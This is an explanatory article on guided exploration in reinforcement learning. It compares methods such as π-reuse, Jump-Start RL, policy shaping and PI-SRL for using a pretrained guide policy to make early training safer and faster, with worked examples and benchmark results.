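# Guided exploration in reinforcement learning: using a pretrained policy to make early learning safer and faster

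## How an untrained agent causes harm, and how a guide can reduce it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it usually acts worst at the beginning, when it has tried very little. Bad early behaviour in a simulator only wastes computing time, but on a physical robot, or in a system that people depend on, it can break things or hurt someone.

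Guided exploration is a family of methods for the early period of training. A pretrained policy, the guide, influences or replaces the actions of a new agent, the learner, while the learner trains. (Papers also call the guide a teacher, advisor, expert, prior, backup or source policy, and the learner a student.) Researchers hope the guide will reduce harmful actions and speed up learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a guide can also steer the learner toward promising parts of its environment, whereas most earlier work used guides mainly for protection.

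### A robot on a table

In a simple example, a small robot moves on a table five squares long and one square deep, with a wall along the back, a stop at each end, and an open front edge. The robot starts on the leftmost square, and a parcel lies on the rightmost. At each step the robot can wait, move left, move right, push back against the wall (which does nothing), or drive forward over the edge. If it falls, a tether catches it and returns it to the square it left. After 20 steps the attempt ends and the robot goes back to the start.

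The *state* is the information on which the agent bases its choice, here the robot's square and whether it has reached the parcel yet. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. After every action the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, here 1 when the robot first reaches the parcel and 0 otherwise. One 20-step attempt is an *episode*. The agent tries to maximise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

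$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the third step counts for 0.9² = 0.81.

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state onward under some policy. A *Q-function* does the same for a state together with a first action, so the agent can compare the actions open to it. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each pair. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way toward what it has just observed:

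$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an estimate. If α is 0.5 and all estimates start at zero, the first time the robot steps right onto the parcel's square, the estimate for that move rises to 0.5 and every other estimate stays at zero. In a later episode, the estimate for the move before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Information about the parcel spreads backward roughly one square at a time, and until it reaches the starting square, all five actions there look equally good.

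So the agent picks at random. If each of the five actions has probability 1/5 and one of them drives the agent over the edge, the expected number of falls in 20 steps is 20 × 1/5 = 4. The chance of finishing an episode without a fall is 0.8²⁰, a little over 1%. Without the tether, the agent could fall only once, on average at the fifth step.

Random exploration can keep causing harm even after the agent has learned the task. A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random action with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, a robot that has learned the task perfectly still falls an average of 20 × 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.4 times per episode. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the example of a helicopter learning to hover, which this rule may crash repeatedly because a random explorer has to visit a bad state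 before it can label it as bad. The survey concludes that no agent can avoid harm entirely in a high-risk environment without some knowledge from outside its own experience. The robot, for example, has experienced nothing before its first fall that distinguishes the front edge from the wall.

### Harm as a separate quantity

The reward in this example fails to penalize driving over the edge. When the parcel is three moves away, moving right is worth 0.81 and waiting a step is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Driving over the edge is also worth 0.729, because the tether puts the robot back where it was and the robot loses only one step.

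A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each fall. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argue against relying on this. A penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, one that is too large may stop it from learning anything, and the designer cannot check before training which size will give the required safety. Even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not limit the number of falls during training.

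They proposed standardising on the *constrained Markov decision process*, and it remains the usual formulation; *SGPC* (2026) is one recent paper that starts from it. An ordinary Markov decision process is the setup described above, with the next state depending only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a *cost* c, kept apart from the reward, and a *cost budget* d. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

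$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

For the robot on the table, the cost c is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. If costs are added without discounting, as in Ray and colleagues' benchmark, the random robot has an expected cost of 4 per episode, which exceeds a budget of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same behaviour has an expected cost of about 1.76, so a budget means little without its discount factor.

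Because the constraint is on expected cost, the budget limits the average cost per episode and does not forbid every harmful act. If each fall has a cost of 1, a robot that falls ten times in one episode out of ten, and never in the other nine, has an average cost of 1 and meets a budget of 1. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* that their constraint applies to whole episodes, so it permits a few unsafe actions in each. In this field, calling a policy "safe" often means only that it stays within budget on average.

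*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists several stricter definitions, including one that requires the total cost to stay within budget with probability 1 and another that requires the same of the cost at every step. It also uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe state in an episode is no greater than the expected number of unsafe states. If each fall counts as one unsafe state, a budget of 0.05 falls limits the chance of any fall to 5%, while a budget of 1 doesn't limit it. Tail measures are stricter than a budget on expected cost but less strict than a probability-1 requirement. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions one called conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over some worst fraction of episodes.

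It also matters when the budget has to hold. Ray and colleagues trained several algorithms on 18 simulated environments in which a robot performs a task among hazards. One was PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a penalty on cost that adjusts itself during training. By the end of training, its excess over the budget was only about 3% of unconstrained PPO's. But its cost per step over the whole of training was still about a quarter of unconstrained PPO's, though the budget allowed some of that cost. Its final return was also about a quarter of unconstrained PPO's. Wendl and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that every policy the agent deploys, from the first episode to the last, must keep its expected cost within d. The agent may collect little reward while it learns, but it may not exceed the budget in an early episode and compensate later.

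### Where a guide comes in

García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning into two branches. In the first, researchers change the objective so that the agent maximises its worst-case return, trades return against risk, or maximises return under constraints. In the second, they keep the objective and change how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Guided exploration belongs to the second branch, in the category García and Fernández call teacher advice, where a human or a controller that need not be expert in the task supplies actions during learning.

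They objected that constraints "do not prevent the fatal consequences in the short term". That seems right for an untrained agent, which cannot yet predict which actions will violate a constraint. But the two branches combine well. Yang and colleagues, like Wendl and colleagues, define safety by a cost budget and then use a guide to stay within it while the learner is unreliable.

A pretrained policy can also be used in ways that are easy to confuse with guiding actions. A designer can copy the guide's weights, the numbers that define its neural network, into the learner and continue training. The robot on the table then starts out with careful habits, but the first updates for reaching the parcel change the same weights, and nothing in the procedure keeps it careful. A designer can also train the learner to imitate the guide, for instance by adding reward for actions the guide would probably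 choose. This shapes the learner's final policy, but a half-trained imitator can still drive over the edge.

In guided exploration proper, the guide's action replaces the learner's or shifts the learner's action probabilities, under one of several mixing rules. The resulting combination of guide and learner is the *behaviour policy*. If a competent guide takes the step, the robot stays on the table however poor the learner is. However, the learner must then learn from actions it did not choose, which some algorithms cannot do. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) also point out, in *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors*, that an agent whose actions are merely overridden does not actively learn to imitate the guide.

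García and Fernández warned that a good initialisation cannot by itself prevent harm during later exploration, and that an agent that imitates demonstrations is limited by them and doesn't learn what to do in states they don't cover. Yang and colleagues later tested much of this in three simulated navigation environments, running each method ten times. Their guide had learned to move around safely without knowing the goal. Two algorithms that continued training from pretrained weights exceeded the cost budget, even though they had been pretrained with the new task's full observations, which the guide never had. The version in which the guide took over after an episode's first unsafe event stayed within budget throughout training.

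Yang and colleagues also tested a learner that chose every action itself but was still rewarded for imitating the guide. Its final policy was safe, but it exceeded the budget early in training, so in these tasks the early safety came from the guide's actions. These results all come from simulations with one family of robots and hazards, so it is uncertain how far they apply elsewhere.

### Measuring what the guide contributes

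Using a guide is a form of transfer learning, in which experience from a *source task* (where the guide trained) helps with a *target task* (which the learner must master). *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes the usual measures of transfer and their drawbacks. Yang and colleagues added the two safety measures at the bottom of the table. Each measure in the table compares learning with transfer against learning from scratch.

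| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | Performance at the very start of the target task | Ignores all the learning that follows |
| Time to threshold | Learning time needed to reach a set performance level | Depends on the level chosen |
| Final (asymptotic) performance | Performance once learning has levelled off | It is hard to tell when that has happened |
| Total reward | Reward summed over all of training | Depends on how long training runs |
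| Transfer ratio | Difference in total reward, divided by the total without transfer | Shifts if every episode gains a constant bonus |
| Safety jump-start | How close the cost of the first episodes lies to the budget | Ignores harm later in training |
| Time to safety | Steps taken before expected cost comes within budget | Ignores harm later in training |

The transfer ratio is the most fragile of these measures. In an example from Taylor and Stone, the total reward is 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, a ratio of 1.0. If a bonus adds 500 to both totals, the ratio drops to 0.5, though neither agent behaves differently.

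When Yang and colleagues calculate safety jump-start, they don't count improvement below the budget. In the table example, the budget is 1 fall per episode and a learner from scratch begins at 4. A guided learner that begins at 1.5 has a safety jump-start of 2.5. One that begins at 0.2 has a safety jump-start of 3, not 3.8.

Neither safety measure shows when a learner stays within budget under the guide's control but exceeds it once the guide is withdrawn. Detecting this requires something like the *cost rate* of Ray and colleagues, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. The random robot's cost rate is 0.2. The cost rate can also miss high costs early in training if the run is very long, because it averages over every step.

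Any of these comparisons can also favour learning without the guide. *Negative transfer* is learning that is slower, worse or more harmful with the transferred knowledge than without it. A good jumpstart may be weak evidence of the learner's own ability, because the guide may be choosing most of the actions in the first episodes. Yang and colleagues therefore report return and cost twice, once for the behaviour policy and once for the learner acting alone.

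Training the guide on a source task also takes time. Taylor and Stone distinguish a *total time* scenario, which includes this time, from a *target task time* scenario, which treats it as already spent and counts only the time spent learning the target task. Most of the methods they surveyed were evaluated without counting source training, even when a person had chosen the source task specifically to help with the target.

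Whether a guide reduces total training can depend on whether its own training is counted. Suppose a learner needs 100,000 steps from scratch and 40,000 with a guide that took 90,000 steps to train. The guide saves 60,000 steps on the target task, but the total is 30,000 steps higher when its own training is included. With a second target task of the same kind, the total is 170,000 steps with the guide and 200,000 without it. Yang and colleagues leave the guide's training out of their evaluation, arguing that one guide can serve many target tasks, so its training steps per task fall as the number of tasks grows. That is fair if there are later tasks and the guide suits them.

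Evaluations should count harm separately from training steps. Yang and colleagues let their guide behave unsafely during its training because they assume a simulator or a controlled environment, where a fall injures nobody. If the guide instead learned on the physical table, its falls there should count toward the total harm, and a perfect safety record on the target task may only mean that the damage happened earlier. García and Fernández raised the same problem for transfer in general, since an agent has to learn the source task somewhere and cannot always do so safely.

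## Mixing the guide's actions with the learner's

Anyone who trains a learner with a guide must decide which of them controls the robot at each step. Some researchers pick between the two at random. Others let the guide start each episode and the learner finish it. Still others multiply the two policies' action probabilities. This choice affects safety because it determines when an unskilled learner is in control.

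### Choosing at random: π-reuse

*Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) introduced a rule called π-reuse. At each step, the agent takes the guide's action with probability ψ and otherwise acts ε-greedily on the new policy, so it also tries some random actions. It updates its Q-function after each step, whichever policy chose the action. Q-learning allows this because it can learn about one policy while the agent follows another.

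The agent begins every episode with the same ψ and multiplies it by a factor υ after each step. Fernández and Veloso set ψ to 1 and υ to 0.95 after some informal trials. Counting steps from 0, the probability of following the guide at step h is then

$$\psi_h = 0.95^h$$

They also tied ε to this schedule. In their notation ε is the chance of taking the best-looking action, the reverse of the usual convention, and they set it to 1 − ψ_h. At step h the agent therefore takes

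- the guide's action with probability ψ_h,
- the learner's best-looking action with probability (1 − ψ_h)²,
- a random action with probability ψ_h(1 − ψ_h).

At step 10, the agent follows the guide about 60% of the time, follows its own best estimate about 16%, and acts at random about 24%. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps. Over a full episode, the agent follows the guide for about 20 steps, follows its own best estimate for about 70, and acts at random for about 10.

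Suppose the robot on the five-square table uses this schedule with a guide that never drives over the edge. In 20 steps, the guide acts 12.8 times on average and the learner 7.2 times. An untrained learner's choices are effectively random, so each has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a fall. The expected number of falls drops from 4 without the guide to 7.2 × 1/5 ≈ 1.4 with it, which is still over a budget of 1 fall per episode. The chance of an episode without a fall rises from about 1% to about 22%.

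Most of the remaining falls come late, with about 0.4 in the first ten steps and 1.0 in the last ten. Longer episodes make this worse. Over 100 steps, an untrained robot would fall 20 times without the guide and 16 times with it.

The robot would also still fall sometimes after learning the task, because ψ resets to 1 at the start of every episode and the random actions resume. Even with a perfect learned policy, it would take about 3.9 random actions per 20-step episode and fall about 0.8 times, twice as often as under ordinary ε-greedy exploration with a 10% chance of a random action.

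Fernández and Veloso used a simulated robot that searched for a goal in an office of 24 by 21 squares, and they measured its average reward over 2,000 episodes. Compared with learning from scratch, reward rose sooner with guides trained for nearby goals and was lower with guides trained for very different tasks. They did not test for harm, and a robot that ran into a wall stayed where it was.

*Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (2012) stresses that the agent decides at every step whether to follow the guide, rather than committing to follow it for several steps. The designer therefore doesn't have to define when the guide should start and stop. But this looks like a weakness where safety depends on several correct actions in a row. If a car needs five consecutive steps of braking, and the agent follows its guide with probability 0.6 at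 each step, the guide chooses all five actions only about 8% of the time.

*Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a method similar to π-reuse. It keeps the ε-greedy rule of DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, but takes the exploratory action from a reference model called Jev instead of drawing it uniformly at random. In DQN, ε usually starts near 1 and shrinks over training, so early in training the reference model would choose most actions at every point in an episode. On the table, a careful reference model would also eliminate the falls that random exploration causes even in a fully trained robot.

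### Letting the guide go first: Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, divided each episode by time. In their method, JSRL, an episode has H steps. The guide takes the first h and the learner takes the rest. Training starts with h equal to H, so at first the guide does everything, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the guide for h steps, then the learner until the episode ends.
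2. Add the experience to a dataset and train the learner on it.
3. Evaluate the combination of guide and learner. If its performance reaches a threshold β, move to a smaller h.
4. Repeat until the learner acts alone.

A variant, JSRL-Random, draws h at random for each episode instead of following the gradual schedule. In an earlier blog post, *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (2022), Uchendu and Xiao explained that the guide can be a hand-written script, a trained policy or even a live human, as long as it does better than random exploration.

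Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL) is meant for tasks in which an untrained agent almost never receives a reward. For example, a lock might require 20 choices in a row, with five options each time and a reward only if all 20 are right. An agent choosing at random would open it about once in 5²⁰ attempts, or 95 trillion. If a guide makes the first 19 choices correctly, the learner needs about five attempts to find the last one. The guide then makes only the first 18 choices, and the learner, which already knows the 20th, needs about five more attempts to find the 19th. Working backward like this, the learner can open the whole lock after about 100 attempts.

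Uchendu and colleagues proved a general version of this. Using a lock of this kind, they show that an ε-greedy learner whose estimates all start at zero can need an amount of experience that grows exponentially with H. With JSRL the amount grows only polynomially, on the condition that the guide visits the right states. Let d*_h(s) be the probability that an optimal policy is in state s at step h, and let d^g_h(s) be the same probability for the guide. They assume that some number C satisfies

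$$\frac{d^{*}_h(s)}{d^{g}_h(s)} \le C$$

for every step and every state the optimal policy visits. (They state the condition for features of the state, so states that share the same features count as one.) If the optimal policy is in a certain state at step 10 in half of all episodes and the guide is there in 5%, then C is at least 10. If the guide never gets there, no C is large enough. The guide may choose poor actions, as long as it keeps turning up in the states that matter.

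For a task with S states and A actions, after T samples, the learner's expected return then falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}\,A}{T^{1/2}}$$

Halving this bound takes four times the experience. If the guide's C is ten times larger, the learner needs 100 times the experience for the same bound. A guide that guessed at random would reach the lock's last choice only once in 5¹⁹ attempts on average, so C would be exponential in the length of the lock and the advantage would disappear.

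The proof covers a simplified version of JSRL that explores only at the first step after the guide stops, whereas in the experiments the learner trained on all of its steps. Other algorithms achieve polynomial bounds without a guide by seeking out actions whose value is uncertain, but Uchendu and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is hard to estimate with neural networks. The theorem concerns only return and puts no limit on the harm the learner does while collecting its T samples.

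#### Benchmark results from 2023

Uchendu and colleagues tested JSRL on tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data. They pretrained a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. They then trained for another million steps, either with IQL alone or with JSRL using the pretrained policy as the guide. The table gives average scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The "ant" is a simulated four-legged robot.

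| Task | Recorded steps | IQL alone | IQL with JSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a medium maze, varied goals | 10,000 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| Ant in a medium maze, varied goals | 100,000 | 15.7 | 81.5 |
| Ant in a medium maze, varied goals | 1,000,000 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Ant in a large maze, varied goals | 100,000 | 4.1 | 34.4 |
| Ant in a large maze, varied goals | 1,000,000 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Robot hand opening a door | 10,000 | 10.6 | 4.3 |
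| Robot hand opening a door | 100,000 | 50.2 | 28.5 |

JSRL helped most when recorded data was scarce, and in most of the mazes the gain disappeared with the full dataset. In the door task it did worse than IQL alone, and its results varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 19.5 points around the mean of 28.5.

The pattern was similar in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick out a particular object from camera images. With 20 demonstrations, JSRL combined with QT-Opt, a Q-learning method for grasping, succeeded in 54% of attempts, compared with 29% for QT-Opt alone and 44% for AW-Opt, the best competing method. With 20,000 demonstrations, JSRL and AW-Opt both reached 55%.

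In the grasping tasks, JSRL-Random learned more slowly than JSRL at first but ended at about the same level. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that the largest benefit may come from the states the guide reaches, more than from the order in which the learner practises them. In the mazes with limited data, though, JSRL's gradual schedule usually did better.

These comparisons are now dated, since most of the competing algorithms are from 2018 to 2021. More recent researchers still have the guide act first, and have concentrated on when it should hand control to the learner.

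#### What followed in 2025 and 2026

JSRL reduces the number of steps the guide takes when measured performance passes a test, and this test needs tuning. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) examines a version with a tolerance for how far the latest returns can fall below the best so far. A large tolerance withdrew the guide quickly and could make performance collapse, while a small one held back improvement. Near-optimal guides needed a small tolerance and mediocre guides a large one, so no single setting suited both. A designer could find the right setting by trying several in the real environment, but Wang and colleagues note that this isn't possible with, for example, the heating system of an occupied hospital.

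Automatic Jump Start uses recorded experience to estimate how well the guide and learner would perform together, and lets the learner control more steps of each episode only when the estimate is good enough. In tests on three simulated walking and running robots, with three qualities of recorded data and 15 runs each, it improved about as much as soft actor-critic, a standard fast-learning algorithm, with a much smaller drop in performance during training. With near-optimal data for one of the robots, the learner ended up controlling fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode, so a cautious handover can leave a good guide in control of most steps even at the end of training.

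*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns how to hand control from the guide to the learner. It divides each episode into blocks of 100 steps and gives each block to the guide with probability λ, otherwise to the learner. The blocks are long because a single step gives almost no information about which policy is better. The training algorithm raises λ when the guide's blocks earn clearly more reward than the learner's and lowers it when they don't. A small penalty for using the guide pushes λ toward zero once the two perform equally well. Without this penalty, λ stayed above zero on 13 of 25 control tasks.

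On 34 simulated tasks, Affinita and colleagues' method needed a median of 5.1 million steps to reach 75% of the best return that any method achieved. JSRL needed 5.8 million, and the standard algorithm PPO, without a guide, needed 11.9 million. Their average final returns were 0.96, 0.89 and 0.67 respectively, on a scale where 1 is the best method's return on each task. Versions that withdrew the guide on a fixed schedule did worse overall, and no one schedule suited every task. The researchers had to adapt JSRL for this comparison because its inventors designed it for algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions, which PPO cannot do.

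The biggest difference came in a test where a simulated vehicle had to cross a slippery lake full of holes. The guide planned routes too close to the holes and never reached the other side. The learner trained with an adjustable λ crossed in 98.5% of episodes, compared with 28% for JSRL. This is only one environment, but the result supports the idea in JSRL's theory that a guide can be useful for the places it reaches even when its actions are wrong.

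Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) move further from the original rule in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*. They take occasional suggestions from a large pretrained robot model and reward the learner for moving in a similar direction, then remove this influence once returns start to climb. The method more than halved the experience needed in several manipulation tasks. However, the robot never executes the guide's actions, so the guide cannot stop the learner from taking a harmful action.

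Language models are now trained with a method that closely resembles JSRL. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model the opening of a correct solution to a hard mathematics problem and train it to finish the rest. The opening corresponds to the guide's first h steps. They prove an exponential-versus-polynomial separation like the one for the lock, and their method reached the same training reward twice as fast as the strongest alternative, even counting the computation spent finding the solutions.

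Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, keeps adjusting the length of the opening so that the model succeeds about half the time, then shortens it to nothing in roughly the last fifth of training. He aims for half because this training method learns by comparing attempts, and a batch that all fail or all succeed gives it nothing to compare. A small model trained this way solved 2.1 times as many new problems as it did with the standard method, using the same computation apart from a one-time calibration. A wrong answer in this kind of training does no harm, so both results are evidence only about speed.

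### Multiplying the probabilities: policy shaping

With policy shaping, the agent combines the two policies before it picks an action. For each action it multiplies the learner's probability π_L by the guide's probability π_G, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_L(a \mid s)\,\pi_G(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} \pi_L(b \mid s)\,\pi_G(b \mid s)}$$

Suppose the learner gives three actions probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the guide gives them (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.06, 0.03 and 0.08, which add up to 0.17. Dividing each product by 0.17 gives mixed probabilities of about (0.35, 0.18, 0.47). The guide's preferred action is now the most likely, but the learner's preferred action still has a probability of about 0.35.

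This rule needs no schedule for withdrawing the guide, because the guide's influence shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. If the learner later becomes sure of the first action, with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the same guide changes the mixture only to about (0.92, 0.01, 0.07). But the learner can also become sure of a bad action. Say the guide gives driving over the edge a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally among the other four actions. With an untrained learner, the robot drives over the edge 1% of the time. If the learner has come to give that action a probability of 0.99, the mixture gives it 0.8. The guide can rule out an action only by giving it a probability of exactly zero.

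Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues adapted policy shaping in *The Actor-Advisor* (2019). They also describe softening the guide's advice by adding 1 to each of its probabilities before multiplying. In the three-action example, the guide's numbers become (1.1, 1.1, 1.8) and the mixture becomes about (0.56, 0.28, 0.15), close to the learner's own preferences. With this change, the guide can at most double the odds of one action relative to another.

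Softening helps when the guide comes from a different task and some of its advice is wrong, and Plisnier and colleagues used it this way in a transfer experiment. But a softened guide can no longer rule out any action. On the five-square table, an unsoftened guide that gives the fall a probability of zero prevents every fall. With 1 added to each of the guide's probabilities, an untrained robot drives over the edge with probability 1/6, compared with 1/5 without a guide, and still falls an average of 3.3 times in 20 steps.

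*CFG-Policy* (2026) describes a loosely related method for diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. At each step, the agent takes a weighted sum of the directions proposed by a frozen policy and a trainable one. In diffusion models, adding these directions corresponds roughly to multiplying the two policies' action distributions. After training, the designer keeps only the trainable policy.

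#### How the learner trains on mixed actions

The Actor-Advisor applies policy shaping to *policy-gradient* learning. These methods adjust the action probabilities directly, making an action more likely when a high return follows it. The ordinary version requires the agent to draw its actions from the policy it is training, so a guide that interferes can spoil the learning. Plisnier and colleagues solved this by treating the mixture itself as the policy being trained. For an action a followed by return R, the learner's parameters θ change in the direction

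$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = R\,\nabla_\theta \Big[\log \pi_L(a \mid s) + \log \pi_G(a \mid s) - \log \sum_b \pi_L(b \mid s)\,\pi_G(b \mid s)\Big]$$

They worked out two limiting cases. If the guide gives every action the same probability, the last two terms cancel and ordinary policy-gradient learning remains, so the guide has no effect. If the guide allows only one action, π_G(a) is 1, the sum reduces to π_L(a), and the whole bracket is zero, so the learner learns nothing from that step.

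In the cases between these extremes, the gradient on the chosen action's score is R(1 − π(a | s)) if the learner's network scores each action and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in most such networks. In the three-action example, the guide raises the third action's probability from 0.1 to 0.47, which reduces the gradient from 0.9R to 0.53R when the learner takes that action. The gradient shrinks to zero as the guide becomes certain of that action.

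Plisnier and colleagues see the zero as an advantage, because a backup policy can cover large parts of the environment without disturbing what the learner knows elsewhere. But if the backup policy always turns a robot away from the edge, the robot gets no direct training in turning away by itself. What it learns in other places may or may not carry over, because the same network handles all states. Removing the backup policy at the end of training could therefore make the edge dangerous again.

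#### A test with a backup policy

Plisnier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot, also on a table. It had to travel from near a corner to a charging station in the middle and line up to dock within 2,000 steps. It could move forward a short distance or turn left or right. It earned 100 points for docking and lost 50 for falling off, which ended the episode.

A hand-written backup policy forced the learner to turn when it was too close to an edge and facing it. A simple heuristic turned the learner toward the correct angle when it was near the charger but pointing the wrong way. The rest of the time, the guide gave every action equal weight and so had no effect.

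The Actor-Advisor learned faster and reached higher returns than a version in which the same guides overrode the robot's actions and the learner trained as if it had chosen the guides' actions itself. So how the learner accounted for the guides' actions affected how well it learned. A robot without help learned slowly.

The test is weak evidence of safety. Plisnier and colleagues reported learning curves but did not count falls. They also switched on the backup policy and the heuristic together, so the curves don't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding the edge and how much came from help with docking. They did not report how the robot behaved after the backup policy was removed.

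### Why π-reuse and JSRL do not make learning safe

Fernández and Veloso designed π-reuse to make learning faster. JSRL has the same aim, as Wang and colleagues say explicitly, and was never meant to protect against drops in performance. Both rules protect the robot at the start of an episode and then leave an unskilled learner in charge. In a 100-step episode with π-reuse, the guide takes about 18 of the first 50 steps and between one and two of the last 50. In JSRL, the guide has no influence after step h, however close the robot is to the edge.

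A guide that acts first can even add danger. JSRL helps by bringing the learner to states it would rarely find by itself, but in some tasks those states are hazardous. For example, if the guide flies a drone to 50 metres and then hands over control, the learner can crash from much higher than it could have reached alone.

Wang and colleagues argue that the end of an episode is a sensible place to start letting the learner act, because a mistake there has little time to lower the total reward. They are right about reward, but a fall at step 20 damages an untethered robot as badly as a fall at step 1.

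The test for withdrawing the guide has the same flaw. Suppose a JSRL guide on the five-square table walks straight to the parcel, which takes four steps. This collects the only reward in the episode, so the combined policy gets a perfect score for every h from 20 down to 4, whatever the learner does afterward. If the guide's own return passes the threshold, the schedule can lower h from 20 to 4 without the learner having learned anything. An untrained learner then controls 16 steps and falls 3.2 times per episode.

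A designer could partly fix this by measuring falls as well as return before each reduction in h. When h is 15, even a random learner acts for only 5 steps and falls once on average, which just meets a budget of 1 fall. The designer could keep h at 15 until the learner fell less often. JSRL as published has no such check, and estimating a fall rate takes many episodes in which the robot may fall.

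The newer adaptive methods have the same problem. Affinita and colleagues adjust λ according to reward, so a learner that earns more will still replace its guide even if it causes more damage. Their blocks of 100 steps also leave the learner unsupervised for long periods, since a complete episode on the table would fit inside one block.

π-reuse and JSRL are limited because they use only the step count to decide whether the guide or the learner acts. They treat a robot about to drive over the edge the same as one standing safely against the wall. Policy shaping can do better because the guide influences the choice of action at every step and can vary its advice with the state. The backup policy, for example, intervened only when the robot was near an edge and facing it.

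## Handing control to the guide when danger appears

A designer can also let the guide take over at a sign of danger, regardless of the step count. The sign may be a state unlike any the learner has visited, an action the guide would almost never choose, or a harmful event that has just happened. The choice of sign determines how much harm the learner can do before the guide takes over. The designer must also decide when the learner gets control back, which can be at the next step or only in the next episode.

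### Unfamiliar states

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, took unfamiliarity as the sign of danger. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), needs a guide that does the task safely but not especially well. It stores experience as a list of cases, each containing a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the state's value. Let d be the distance from the current state to the nearest stored one. The risk of the current state depends only on whether d is below a threshold θ:

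$$\text{risk}(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d < \theta \text{ (known state)} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise (unknown state)} \end{cases}$$

The learner acts in known states and the guide acts in unknown ones. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the guide acts alone.

PI-SRL first builds a copy of the guide. The copy starts with no cases, so the guide chooses every action at first, and the algorithm stores a new case whenever the guide acts in an unknown state. In a car-parking task, the stored cases covered nearly every step after 40 to 50 attempts. The learner then tries to improve on the copy. In each known state it takes the stored action plus a small random change, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If these changes lead the learner into an unknown state, the guide acts until the learner is back in a known one. The algorithm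 learns only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far (within 5% in the experiments), and it keeps a changed action only if the result was better than expected.

Suppose a guide always drives a robot along a wide table about 20 cm from the edge, and θ is 3 cm. If the learner drifts to within 16 cm of the edge, the robot is in an unknown state and the guide steers it back. The guide takes over before any harm occurs, provided it still has room to turn.

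However, PI-SRL checks only the state, not the action. On the five-square table, all five squares would soon count as known, and the robot could drive over the edge from any of them without triggering the guide. PI-SRL depends on a small σ to keep the learner's actions close to stored ones that proved safe. This works for continuous actions such as steering, but not for a choice among five separate moves, which can't be changed by a small amount.

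#### Four simulated tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on parking a car, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter and managing a company. In the parking task, they counted collisions over 500 attempts and averaged the results over ten runs. With σ at 9 × 10⁻⁴, the car never hit anything, but it parked only slightly better than the guide. With σ 100 times larger, it collided in an average of 78.8 attempts, or about 16%. It also earned more reward, about 6.1 per attempt compared with the guide's 4.75, partly because it found a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle.

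The helicopter task had a similar trade-off. Each episode lasted up to 6,000 steps, and the helicopter lost reward for straying from its target position. The guide averaged about −78,000 per episode. Over 5,000 episodes, the three lowest settings of σ caused no crashes, and the best of them averaged about −36,000. The next setting up averaged about −15,000 but caused crashes.

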